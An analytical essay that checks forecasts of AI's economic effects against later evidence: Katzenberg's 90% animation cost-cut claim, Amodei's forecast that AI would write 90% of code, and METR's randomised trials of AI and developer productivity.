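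| Reading | What it required by November 2026 | What the big studios did |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Under 250 artist-years for a top film | Still used crews of hundreds for years |
| Time | About six months | Still took years |
| Cost | About $25 million in 2026 money | Reportedly spent $40–250 million |
| Jobs | Nine in ten animators out of work | Cut staff, but nowhere near 90% |

### What the studios say they save

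One studio, Netflix, has reported a saving of the size Katzenberg forecast, but it was a saving of time on a single sequence. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that generative AI had helped produce a collapsing building for the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than ordinary effects tools could have, which is 90% less time. He added that the show could not have afforded the sequence otherwise. Netflix got a better picture out of the tool, as Blinn's law would suggest, and there is no sign that the series got cheaper. A few months earlier, Sarandos had said that he saw more to gain from making films 10% better than from making them 50% cheaper.

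Other studios have been vaguer. When Lionsgate, which makes the *John Wick* films, let the AI company Runway train a model on its catalogue in 2024, its vice chair Michael Burns said the deal would save money on production. Fortune (2024) reports that the studio planned to begin with storyboards and move on to effects such as explosions. Burns gives no figure for the savings in that article. Netflix paid around $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI film-making company, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase is a large bet on future savings or quality, but it isn't evidence that either has been achieved.

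Lake (2025), in *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, expects AI to make production more efficient without cutting its cost by much, and attributes rising costs to competition between streaming services. Companies that sell AI tools claim larger savings. In *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*, Dean (2026) interviews Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the animation tool Flow Studio, and the interview is presented with the claim that the tool can cut production costs by 95%. A tool could cut a whole film's cost by that much only if it affected at least 95% of the budget.

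### The exposed share of an animated film

One of Katzenberg's own films shows why few budgets are that exposed. For *Shrek 2* (2004), he negotiated with Mike Myers, Eddie Murphy and Cameron Diaz, who reportedly got $10 million each to voice the leads. Those three contracts made up 20% of the film's budget of about $150 million. Even if DreamWorks had paid nothing for artists or computers, the film would still have cost $30 million.

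Studios rarely publish line-by-line budgets, so the table below uses an invented $100 million film whose stars are paid less than those of *Shrek 2*. The middle column shows the budget if AI cuts the cost of making the images by 90% and other costs stay the same. The last column shows it if AI cuts all costs by 90% except those for writers, directors and producers.

| Part of the budget | Cost today | AI makes the pictures | AI does all but the story team's work |
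|---|---|---|---|
| Story, directors, producers | $15m | $15m | $15m |
| Voice cast | $10m | $10m | $1m |
| Design and storyboards | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| Modelling, animation, lighting, effects | $45m | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| Editing, sound, music | $8m | $8m | $0.8m |
| Management, offices, other overheads | $12m | $12m | $1.2m |
| **Total** | **$100m** | **$50.5m** | **$23.5m** |

The exposed share is 55% in the middle column, which cuts the film's cost by about half, and 85% in the last, which cuts it by about three quarters. Both cuts fall short of 90%. The cut for a real film probably lies between the two, since a smaller crew needs less office space and fewer managers, but a studio that sells its films on famous voices will keep paying for them.

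OpenAI supplied tools and computing for *Critterz*, an animated feature meant to showcase its AI, which the makers planned to produce in nine months for under $30 million. DesignRush's *AI in Hollywood Filmmaking* compares this with about three years and $100 million or more for a typical Hollywood animated film. The plan would therefore save about 75% of the time and 70% of the money, which is a lot but well short of the 90% cut that Katzenberg forecast.

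### Features made for $2,000 to $2 million

The most obvious evidence for Katzenberg's forecast is that small companies have released or announced several AI-made features that cost far less than a tenth as much as a studio film.

| Film | Reported cost | Makers' comparison | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merry the Christmas Witch* | $1.5 million | $80 million | About 50 people, 10 months |
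| *The Cully Hill Boys* | $2 million | – | Four weeks |
| *Hell Grind* | About $500,000 | About $50 million | 15 people, two weeks |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | Mid five figures | – | Mostly one person, three months |
| *Dreams of Violets* | $2,000 | $2 million or more | – |

The most widely repeated figure is the first, a saving of $78.5 million, or 98%. It appears in the headline of *فيلم يحقق 78.5 مليون دولار وفورات تكلفة* (2026), from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Both numbers come from the film's director, Tom Walsh, who also runs the company that made it. Walsh estimated that the two-hour fantasy he planned would need about $80 million, and he thought studios would hesitate to spend that much on an unknown story. So no studio had budgeted the film at $80 million, and Walsh would probably not have made it without AI.

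Fifty people working for ten months is about 42 person-years, so $1.5 million leaves at most $36,000 per person-year, before any spending on computing. Many of the fifty must have worked part-time or for low pay. Walsh calls the production a hybrid, with human editors, sound designers and a composer. Human actors recorded the script and helped to shape how the characters moved and sounded, but he replaced their voices with generated ones because the sound would not synchronise. He also thinks that an AI production is only as good as its conventional film crew. Audiences hadn't yet seen the film when Al Bayan reported on it in October 2026.

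*Hell Grind* and *The Cully Hill Boys* both come from Higgsfield AI, which sells AI video software. The company's founder, Alex Mashrabov, supplied the $50 million comparison for *Hell Grind*. A critic for The New World was unsure whether it was true, and found nobody credited for the film on the industry database IMDbPro. The film premiered at a side event in Cannes, not at the festival. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, it was meant to promote the company's tools to Hollywood, and computing accounted for $400,000 of the $500,000.

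Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that Higgsfield spent half of the $2 million cost of *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute comedy with licensed celebrity likenesses, on AI tokens. If video models get cheaper as fast as text models have, generating the same footage a year later would cost $80,000 to $200,000 instead of $1 million. Higgsfield's record suggests that it would spend the savings, since the later of its two films cost four times as much as the earlier one and took twice as long.

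The cheapest film on the list, *Dreams of Violets*, also has the best credentials. According to Prof G Media, it was the first AI-generated live-action feature in the official line-up of a major festival, Tribeca. Its director, Ash Koosha, runs a London studio called Fountain 0. In a press release carried by Morningstar, the studio put the film's cost at $2,000 and predicted that $200 million budgets can fall "close to zero". But $2,000 would pay one person $20 an hour for 100 hours, less than three weeks' work, so the figure can hardly include Koosha's own time or what the studio spent developing its methods.

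Fountain 0's next film, *Odysseus: The Fall*, cost many times more. It runs 135 minutes, and Koosha announced it three days before Christopher Nolan's $250 million *The Odyssey* opened. Fstoppers, a photography site, reports that viewers of the teaser called it "rancid slop". The studio planned to rent the film on its own website for $9.99.

The producers of an AI-assisted film about bitcoin by Doug Liman, an established director, made a similar comparison, saying it would have cost $300 million to make conventionally. TheWrap's *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* reports that this claim drew a good deal of scrutiny, partly because it was hard to see how a film on that subject could cost so much. One of the people behind the film said it still needed skilled crew, such as a lighting technician to tell the software where the light should fall, but fewer set builders and smaller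 camera and transport teams.

In all these comparisons, the person who made the cheap film also estimated the price of the expensive one. Audiences also have to accept the cheap film as a substitute, and the evidence that they do is poor so far. Katzenberg specified a "world-class" animated film. The best recent example of one made on a tiny budget is *Flow*, which opened six months after he spoke, cost €3.5 million and won an Oscar. Its makers used no generative AI. So if he meant only that someone could make a superb animated film for a tenth of the usual cost, that was already nearly true, and AI had little to do with it.

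People who make films with AI say that it is still difficult, including the studio heads Seitz (2026) interviewed that September for *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*. Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica used AI to make an 11-minute film of *Don Quixote*, and Dean (2026) describes what the tools still could not do in *Making an 11-minute animated short using AI exposed serious creative limits*. A feature is about eight times as long. Audiences may also object to AI on principle. Fortune reports that when the independent studio A24 announced a large investment from Google's DeepMind, the backlash from its fans was strong enough that the studio put out a statement.

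Costs do seem to have collapsed for short dramas, which are serials in very brief episodes that people mostly watch on their phones. Ang (2026), in *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?*, reports that Chinese studios are using models from ByteDance and Kling to generate 100-minute short dramas for less than $3,000. These dramas were already cheap by film standards before AI. Viewers don't expect them to look like *Toy Story*, just as readers didn't expect polish from an office newsletter in 1985, so producers can keep the saving.

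### Joe Russo's two years

In April 2023, seven months before Katzenberg spoke, *Avengers: Endgame* co-director Joe Russo made a bolder forecast. He told the film site Collider that there would be a fully AI-generated film within two years. He also imagined a viewer asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring the viewer's own likeness and Marilyn Monroe's, which the AI would make on the spot.

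Landymore (2026), in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, judged the forecast a failure on its third anniversary because nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas. But Russo hadn't said "blockbuster", and his forecast, taken literally, came true on time. Hobbyists were already making feature-length films with AI in 2024, including Hooroo Jackson's animated *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, which had a budget of a few hundred dollars. If the film also has to be good enough for a major festival, Russo was about a year late, since *Dreams of Violets* reached Tribeca in June 2026. No AI-generated film yet competes with the ones Russo directs, and the service he predicted, which would make a romcom on request, doesn't exist yet either.

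Russo's forecast has aged better than Katzenberg's, perhaps because it was about what AI would be able to do, while Katzenberg's was about what it would take to make a top film. Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies, so he had a stake in being believed. *The Electric State*, which he and his brother released in 2025, still cost $320 million, and the AI he has admitted to using in it was for altering voices.

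### The 203,800 "disrupted" jobs

Eight days after Katzenberg's panel, the consulting firm CVL Economics began a survey of 300 entertainment managers across six American industries. The survey ran from 17 November to 22 December 2023, and top executives, senior executives and middle managers each made up about a third of the respondents. Its report forecast that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation.

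The managers said whether they expected AI to consolidate job titles in their division, replace them, or do neither over the next three years, and then estimated the percentage of jobs affected. CVL Economics turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and combined it with official employment figures and data on the tasks in each occupation. For film, television and animation, the result was 21.4% of about 555,000 jobs.

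A job counts as disrupted if AI affects enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merges the work of a sound editor and a sound designer into one new position, both old jobs count, even if one of the two people gets the new one. The report's conclusion says the figure does not necessarily mean 204,000 job losses, but elsewhere the report uses the less careful term "displaced" for the same jobs.

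The estimate leaves out freelancers, who do much of the work in these industries, so CVL Economics thought the true number was probably much higher. It also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, which would lower the net figure. The answers behind the estimate are a little odd, too, because three quarters of the managers said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, but only a quarter of their firms had a generative AI programme in place.

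Four groups that speak for artists commissioned the report: the Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the charitable arm of the National Cartoonists Society. A high estimate helped them argue for protections. That motive doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the managers who supplied the raw figures didn't share it. But the groups that feared AI and the executives who were selling it both had reasons to prefer a dramatic forecast.

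No official statistic counts disrupted jobs, so nobody can say whether the total came to 203,800. Film employment suffered after 2023, but strikes, shrinking television and streaming cuts came in the same period. The survey is more useful as a check on Katzenberg, because other insiders answered a similar question at almost the same time and over the same horizon. They expected AI to affect about a fifth of jobs in film, television and animation. About a third named 3D modellers among the occupations that would lose jobs, and only about 15% named animators. On average, the managers' forecasts were much less dramatic than Katzenberg's, and the big studios' record so far suggests they were closer.

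The managers were too cautious about the technology itself. Only 47% thought that within three years generative AI would be effective at making 3D models for films and games, and 35% expected realistic synthetic actors. By the summer of 2026, a company could make a feature film in four weeks with synthetic versions of real celebrities.

### Early, or wrong

Katzenberg has not withdrawn the forecast. On 23 September 2026, seven weeks before the forecast fell due, he published an essay on X warning Hollywood that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance" (Knapp, 2026, *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*). According to Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026), he advised the industry to stop resisting AI and start shaping how it uses the tools.

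Katzenberg concedes in the essay that people will lose work. He compares them with the musicians who played in cinemas before films had sound (Lang, 2026, *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*). Their jobs "did not come back", he writes, and neither did those of the artists DreamWorks let go when it stopped making hand-drawn films. But sound also made possible the film musical and the modern score. Lang reads the essay as doubling down on the 2023 forecast and finds little in it about what displaced artists would do.

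Two days later he told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that he was starting a studio to make films and television with AI. He argued that lower costs would mean more films and more jobs. That is possible, but if he is right about the 90%, studios would have to make more than ten times as many films for the number of jobs to rise, and cinemas and audiences would need time for them all.

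He also has a financial stake in the outcome. WndrCo, the investment firm he co-founded, helped lead a funding round for Cartwheel, which makes AI tools for 3D animation, according to Cartoon Brew's *Jeffrey Katzenberg-Backed AI Animation Software Cartwheel Raises $10 Million*. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that he and the former head of Sora, OpenAI's video app, have been talking to investors about a startup that would train its own video models.

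Waxman writes that he had spent the past eight months closely following generative AI, which would mean since early 2026. In 2023 he knew animation better than almost anyone, but he may not have known the technology he was forecasting as well.

Katzenberg's defenders can argue that his forecast was early rather than wrong. The tools improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, and a 2023 forecast that 15 people would make a feature in two weeks would have sounded absurd. Studios also move slowly. A big film that uses the new tools from its first day won't be out for some time, so the films of 2026 are weak evidence of what the tools of 2026 can do. And AI insiders' forecasts tend to come true late. Todd's rule of thumb is that they take up to three times as long as expected. By that rule, Katzenberg's three-year forecast would come true by 2032 at the latest.

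The defence that the forecast was only early works better for some readings of it than for others. Labour per film could well fall by 90% in the end, because drawing and animating are the parts of the job most exposed to AI, which is improving at them quickly. But as long as studios compete with famous voices and richer pictures, those costs will remain, and a forecast about the total cost of a top film would still fail in 2032. Whether jobs fall by 90% depends on how many films people want to watch, which Katzenberg knows no better than anyone else. Even where the forecast was only early, it was still wrong about the date, and an animator who changed careers in 2023 because of the headlines would have given up at least three years of work.

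His new studio could provide the best test if it publishes how many people, including contractors, work on its first film and for how long. On the most lenient reading of the forecast, 500 artists who started in November 2026 should finish a world-class film by May 2027. Fifty artists working for five years would also be a tenth of the old labour, and they would have until November 2031.

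## The 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei's forecast about code had a much shorter deadline than Katzenberg's about animation, and Anthropic has since published enough figures to estimate how late it was. Amodei made it on 10 March 2025 in a public interview, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked how AI would affect jobs, he used programming as his example. He thought the world was three to six months from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

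In the same answer he said programmers would still have to decide what the app is for, make the main design choices, fit new code to old code and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while it remained bad at those tasks, but he thought it would eventually do them too.

Press coverage left out much of this. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) presented the forecast as a change that could eliminate thousands of jobs, and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month claim. The article also reports that, in the same week, IBM's CEO, Arvind Krishna, forecast that AI would write only 20–30% of code.

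Amodei's forecast implied that AI would be writing 90% of code by 10 September 2025 at the latest. His twelve-month claim pointed to March 2026, but he said only that it "may" happen, which makes it almost impossible to refute. He gave no probability for either claim.

### Whose code, and which code

Taken literally, the forecast covered all code written anywhere, and nobody has seriously argued that AI was writing 90% of that in September 2025. Amodei defended a narrower version, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly.

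Such a forecast could come true more easily at Anthropic than at most companies, because Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the leading coding tools. Its engineers have good reasons to use it as much as they can, including to find its faults.

About seven months after the forecast, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic, with a minority of teams near 90%. Merged lines are those that engineers add to a shared codebase that colleagues use or the company deploys. Counting any code that was at all useful, such as a script that someone runs once and throws away, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

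These estimates were based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. But Amodei's own figure that September was "70, 80, 90%". At the low end of that range, people write 30% of the lines, three times their share at the high end.

The forecast missed its deadline when measured by merged lines of code, which is probably what most people took Amodei to mean, but it was roughly right on the broadest measure. Redwood also tried to score his confidence. If the middle of his range, four and a half months, was his median, he was giving about a 65% chance that it would happen within six months. A miss at 65% has a Brier score of 0.42, which isn't terrible for a single forecast. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei said the forecast had come true without clearly correcting himself.

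### How late it was inside Anthropic

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that he had not written any code by hand for two months and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson gave Fortune a lower figure, 70–90%.

Anthropic published a more careful number in June. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, company leaders had been quoting 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% is also conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the other lines include code that ordinary software generates automatically.

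Then in October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company reported in the filing that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. Redwood had asked Anthropic to give its figure in a formal document and to define it precisely. The figure is now in a formal document, but Montoro points out that Anthropic never specifies there whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a batch of changes, or how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

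| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" (Amodei) | Not stated |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% (Redwood Research) | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | 10 | "Pretty much 100%" (Cherny), 70–90% (spokesperson) | Not stated |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% (Anthropic) | Merged lines |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% (share filing) | "Contributions" |

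If contributions are roughly the same as merged lines, Anthropic probably reached 90% between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months after the deadline. Reaching it took two to three times the longest horizon Amodei gave, which is about what Todd's rule of thumb would suggest. Redwood, the sceptic, had expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the forecast, which may also have been slightly too early. Measured by merged lines, the "essentially all" claim also missed its March 2026 deadline, though it could be true by now.

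He still deserves a lot of credit. Claude's share of merged lines was in the low single digits until Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a few weeks before he spoke. Nobody extrapolating from that record would have forecast 50% by the autumn.

### Code in the rest of the world

Google is the best comparison among large firms because its executives have repeatedly reported AI's share of its new code. That share was more than 25% when Amodei and Krishna made their forecasts. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google therefore passed Krishna's 20–30% soon after he gave it, but was still below Amodei's 90% seven months after the deadline he had set.

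Most firms were well behind Google. DX, a company that measures how software teams work, put AI's share of the code its customers' developers shipped in early 2026 at about 27%. The share has probably risen since then, but it would have had to more than triple to reach 90%.

AI's share of public code is harder to judge. Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, according to Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. The share for all AI tools is at least that high, because the figure covers only one product and programmers can paste in a model's code without leaving a trace.

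The volume of commits suggests a much higher figure. Anthropic reports that GitHub received roughly 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. If people were still making 1 billion commits a year by hand, as many as all of GitHub's users and programs made in 2025, they would account for only about 7% of the new total. By this crude estimate, machines may already make more than 90% of commits. But many of these could come from hobby projects or from programs that update a file every few minutes, so the estimate is weak evidence about the software that companies pay for.

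By early December 2026, the forecast was nearly 15 months past its deadline, and there is no good evidence that it has come true for professional programming in general.

### Why 90% of the lines isn't 90% of the cost

Even if the forecast had come true everywhere on time, it would matter less to a software buyer than it seems to, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. A hypothetical engineer might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on design, reviewing colleagues' code, testing and repairs.

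| Hours a week | Before AI | AI takes over 90% of writing time | AI writes only the easy 90% of lines, and review grows | The same, but AI also halves testing and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 12 | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Design and discussion | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviewing code | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Testing, repairs, maintenance | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** | **29.2** | **38** | **32** |
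| **Time saved** | – | **27%** | **5%** | **20%** |

AI writes 90% of the lines in each of the last three columns, but the saving ranges from 5% to 27%. The third column is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the tenth of the lines that people still write takes half the writing time, because they keep the hard parts, and that someone has to read all the new code. The last column shows why the saving can grow later even if AI's share of the lines stays the same, since by then the saving depends on whether AI can do the other work.

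AI's share of code can also rise without saving engineers any time. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and a model adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI has written 90% of the code but the engineer is as busy as before. Redwood thought some of this was happening at Anthropic, and guessed that 90% AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that such a small gain would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a long way, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

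Some of the extra code is worth having. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers got a more reliable product, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to do this work for four years, so the fixes didn't save it four years' salary.

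Amodei has made much the same distinction. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the share of code was a weak test, and that people had misunderstood him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described a series of milestones in which models write 90% of the code, then all of it, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only well after that. Anthropic's leaders were putting AI's share of the company's code at around 90% at the time, but Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up its work as a whole by perhaps 15–20%. That would cut the time needed for a given amount of progress by 13–17%.

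### Eight times the code, and then 45 times

Anthropic's reports about its own output give a rough idea of how much the increase in code differs from the savings. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it had polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expected the real figure to be somewhat lower, partly because programmers in a controlled trial had overestimated how much AI sped them up. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it offered little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

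The October filing put code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are very unlikely to have become almost six times as productive from one quarter to the next. Either Anthropic changed what it counts, or agents had begun producing far more code for each useful result.

The 45-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would be 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Engineers who now mostly direct and review can't be typing that much. For people to be writing no more than they did in 2024, the non-Claude share would have to be about 2%. So either Claude's share is well above 90%, or most of the rest is generated automatically rather than typed by people.

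Even a true fourfold productivity gain wouldn't make software 75% cheaper, because the AI costs money too. Suppose an engineer costs $2,000 a day and uses $2,400 of AI a day, the amount OpenAI reported for its median researcher at list prices. The company then pays $4,400 for work that used to cost $8,000, a saving of 45%. With a gain of 2.2 times, it would only break even. AI companies get their models for less than list price and may care more about speed than cost, so they could well use AI this heavily when an ordinary software firm would not.

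The remaining work tends to pile up for people to do. In *Anthropic Technical Expert*, Richmond (2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, as saying that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." Anthropic says code review has become a new bottleneck, which it describes as a case of Amdahl's law. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

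The share of work that AI leads is much lower than the share of code it writes, and is a better guide to cost. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's own models did the rating, which may have affected the percentages, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

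It's hard for outsiders to learn more than this. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

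### "Most, maybe all" of an engineer's work

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a forecast more closely related to cost. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. That includes design, testing and repairs as well as writing code, so if the forecast came true, nearly all of the hours in the invented engineer's week would be exposed. The forecast period runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so about six weeks remain.

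The forecast that AI would write "all" code has not come true. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work, and the company wrote in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. One of its experiments gives an idea of their size. Researchers showed a model real working sessions up to a chosen moment and asked what it would do next. Another model then judged whether that suggestion or the person's actual choice was better. Anthropic's best model won 64% of the time when the person had gone off course, but models won only about 20% of the time when the person had chosen well.

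"Most" is harder to rule out, at least at Anthropic. In May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, though the judge was again a Claude model. When Anthropic fixes the goal and the test in advance, Claude can be far better than a person. In one such exercise, Claude had to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and by April Claude was making it about 52 times as fast. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company announced in early November that it was close to its own threshold for dramatically faster progress.

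These successes are mostly on tasks that people had already chosen and handed over, so they can't show what fraction of the whole job Claude does. The 26% figure comes closest to measuring that, although it covers research as well as engineering, and Claude is probably further ahead in engineering. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August. At the same pace, it would be a little under half in late January 2027, when the forecast period ends. Outside the AI companies, AI was writing about a quarter of the code at the start of the year and is still a long way from doing most of an engineer's work.

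## A controlled trial of how much time AI saves programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the controlled trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, which later made Anthropic wary of its employees' own estimates. The AI tools it tested are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how much time AI saves now. But the trial is still the best test of whether people who know their own work, and have used a tool on it, can tell how much time the tool saves them.

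### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers knew them well, having worked on them for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 saved changes each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110, and the tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens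 and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections that a reviewer asked for.

The coin flip matters because programmers who choose when to use AI tend to choose the tasks that suit it, which makes the tool look better than it is. Writing the task list first kept the jobs the same, so only the time could vary. If researchers had instead counted lines of code or finished changes, AI could have raised the count by writing wordier code or splitting one job into three.

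| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand therefore took about 119 with AI. A developer who believed AI had saved 20% of the time would have put the same task at about 149 minutes by hand.

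The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% more time to 39% more. The slowdown is therefore only just distinguishable from no effect, but the 20% saving that the developers reported is far outside the range. So the evidence that developers overestimated the time AI saved them is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

### Why using the tool didn't correct the belief

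The developers were wrong about the effect of AI, but they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

The forecasters also had no obvious stake in the answer. They were not selling AI tools, and METR offered the outside experts up to $50 or $100 each for an accurate forecast. Experience didn't help the developers much either, since they lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%. A likely reason is that a programmer does each task once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

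Executives who announce how much faster AI has made their engineers often rely on estimates like these. Even a sincere executive who has asked every engineer in the company could be wrong about whether AI sped up their work or slowed it down.

### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues labelled the developers' activity in 74 of the screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

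The researchers examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and AI was often unreliable. The projects were large and complicated, and the developers already knew them so well that they needed less help. AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge of a long-standing contributor, such as why an odd piece of code must stay as it is.

The sample was small and unusual, with only sixteen people. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save a lot of time. They cite two earlier experiments that found time savings of 56% and 21% on set tasks. In the first, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that is very different from most professional work and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data.

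The programmer Simon Willison objected that people need a lot of practice before AI tools speed them up much. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Willison could still be right, since learning to use the tools well could take longer than 50 hours.

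The choice of tasks may have mattered too. METR asked for jobs of two hours or less, which left out long projects and everything in a programmer's job besides programming. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they were allowed to use AI, so they may have been doing more thorough work, though the evidence on this is mixed.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

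METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many programmers were using agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results and explained why it didn't trust them.

| Group | Measured effect of allowing AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% more time (slower) | 2% more to 39% more |
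| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% less time (faster) | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% less time (faster) | 15% less to 9% more |

METR writes the second result as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that these developers took less time. But the intervals for both later groups include no effect, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects people who had presented the 18% as a proven gain.

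The main problem was that many developers would no longer work without AI, even for pay and on only half their tasks. METR had also cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

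If developers withhold even a few tasks, the experiment can miss most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the experiment will show no saving. If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or 47%.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the saving. But the example also shows how a saving can be overstated, because a developer without AI might have skipped the tenth task. AI would then have added a useful piece of work without freeing any of the 18 hours.

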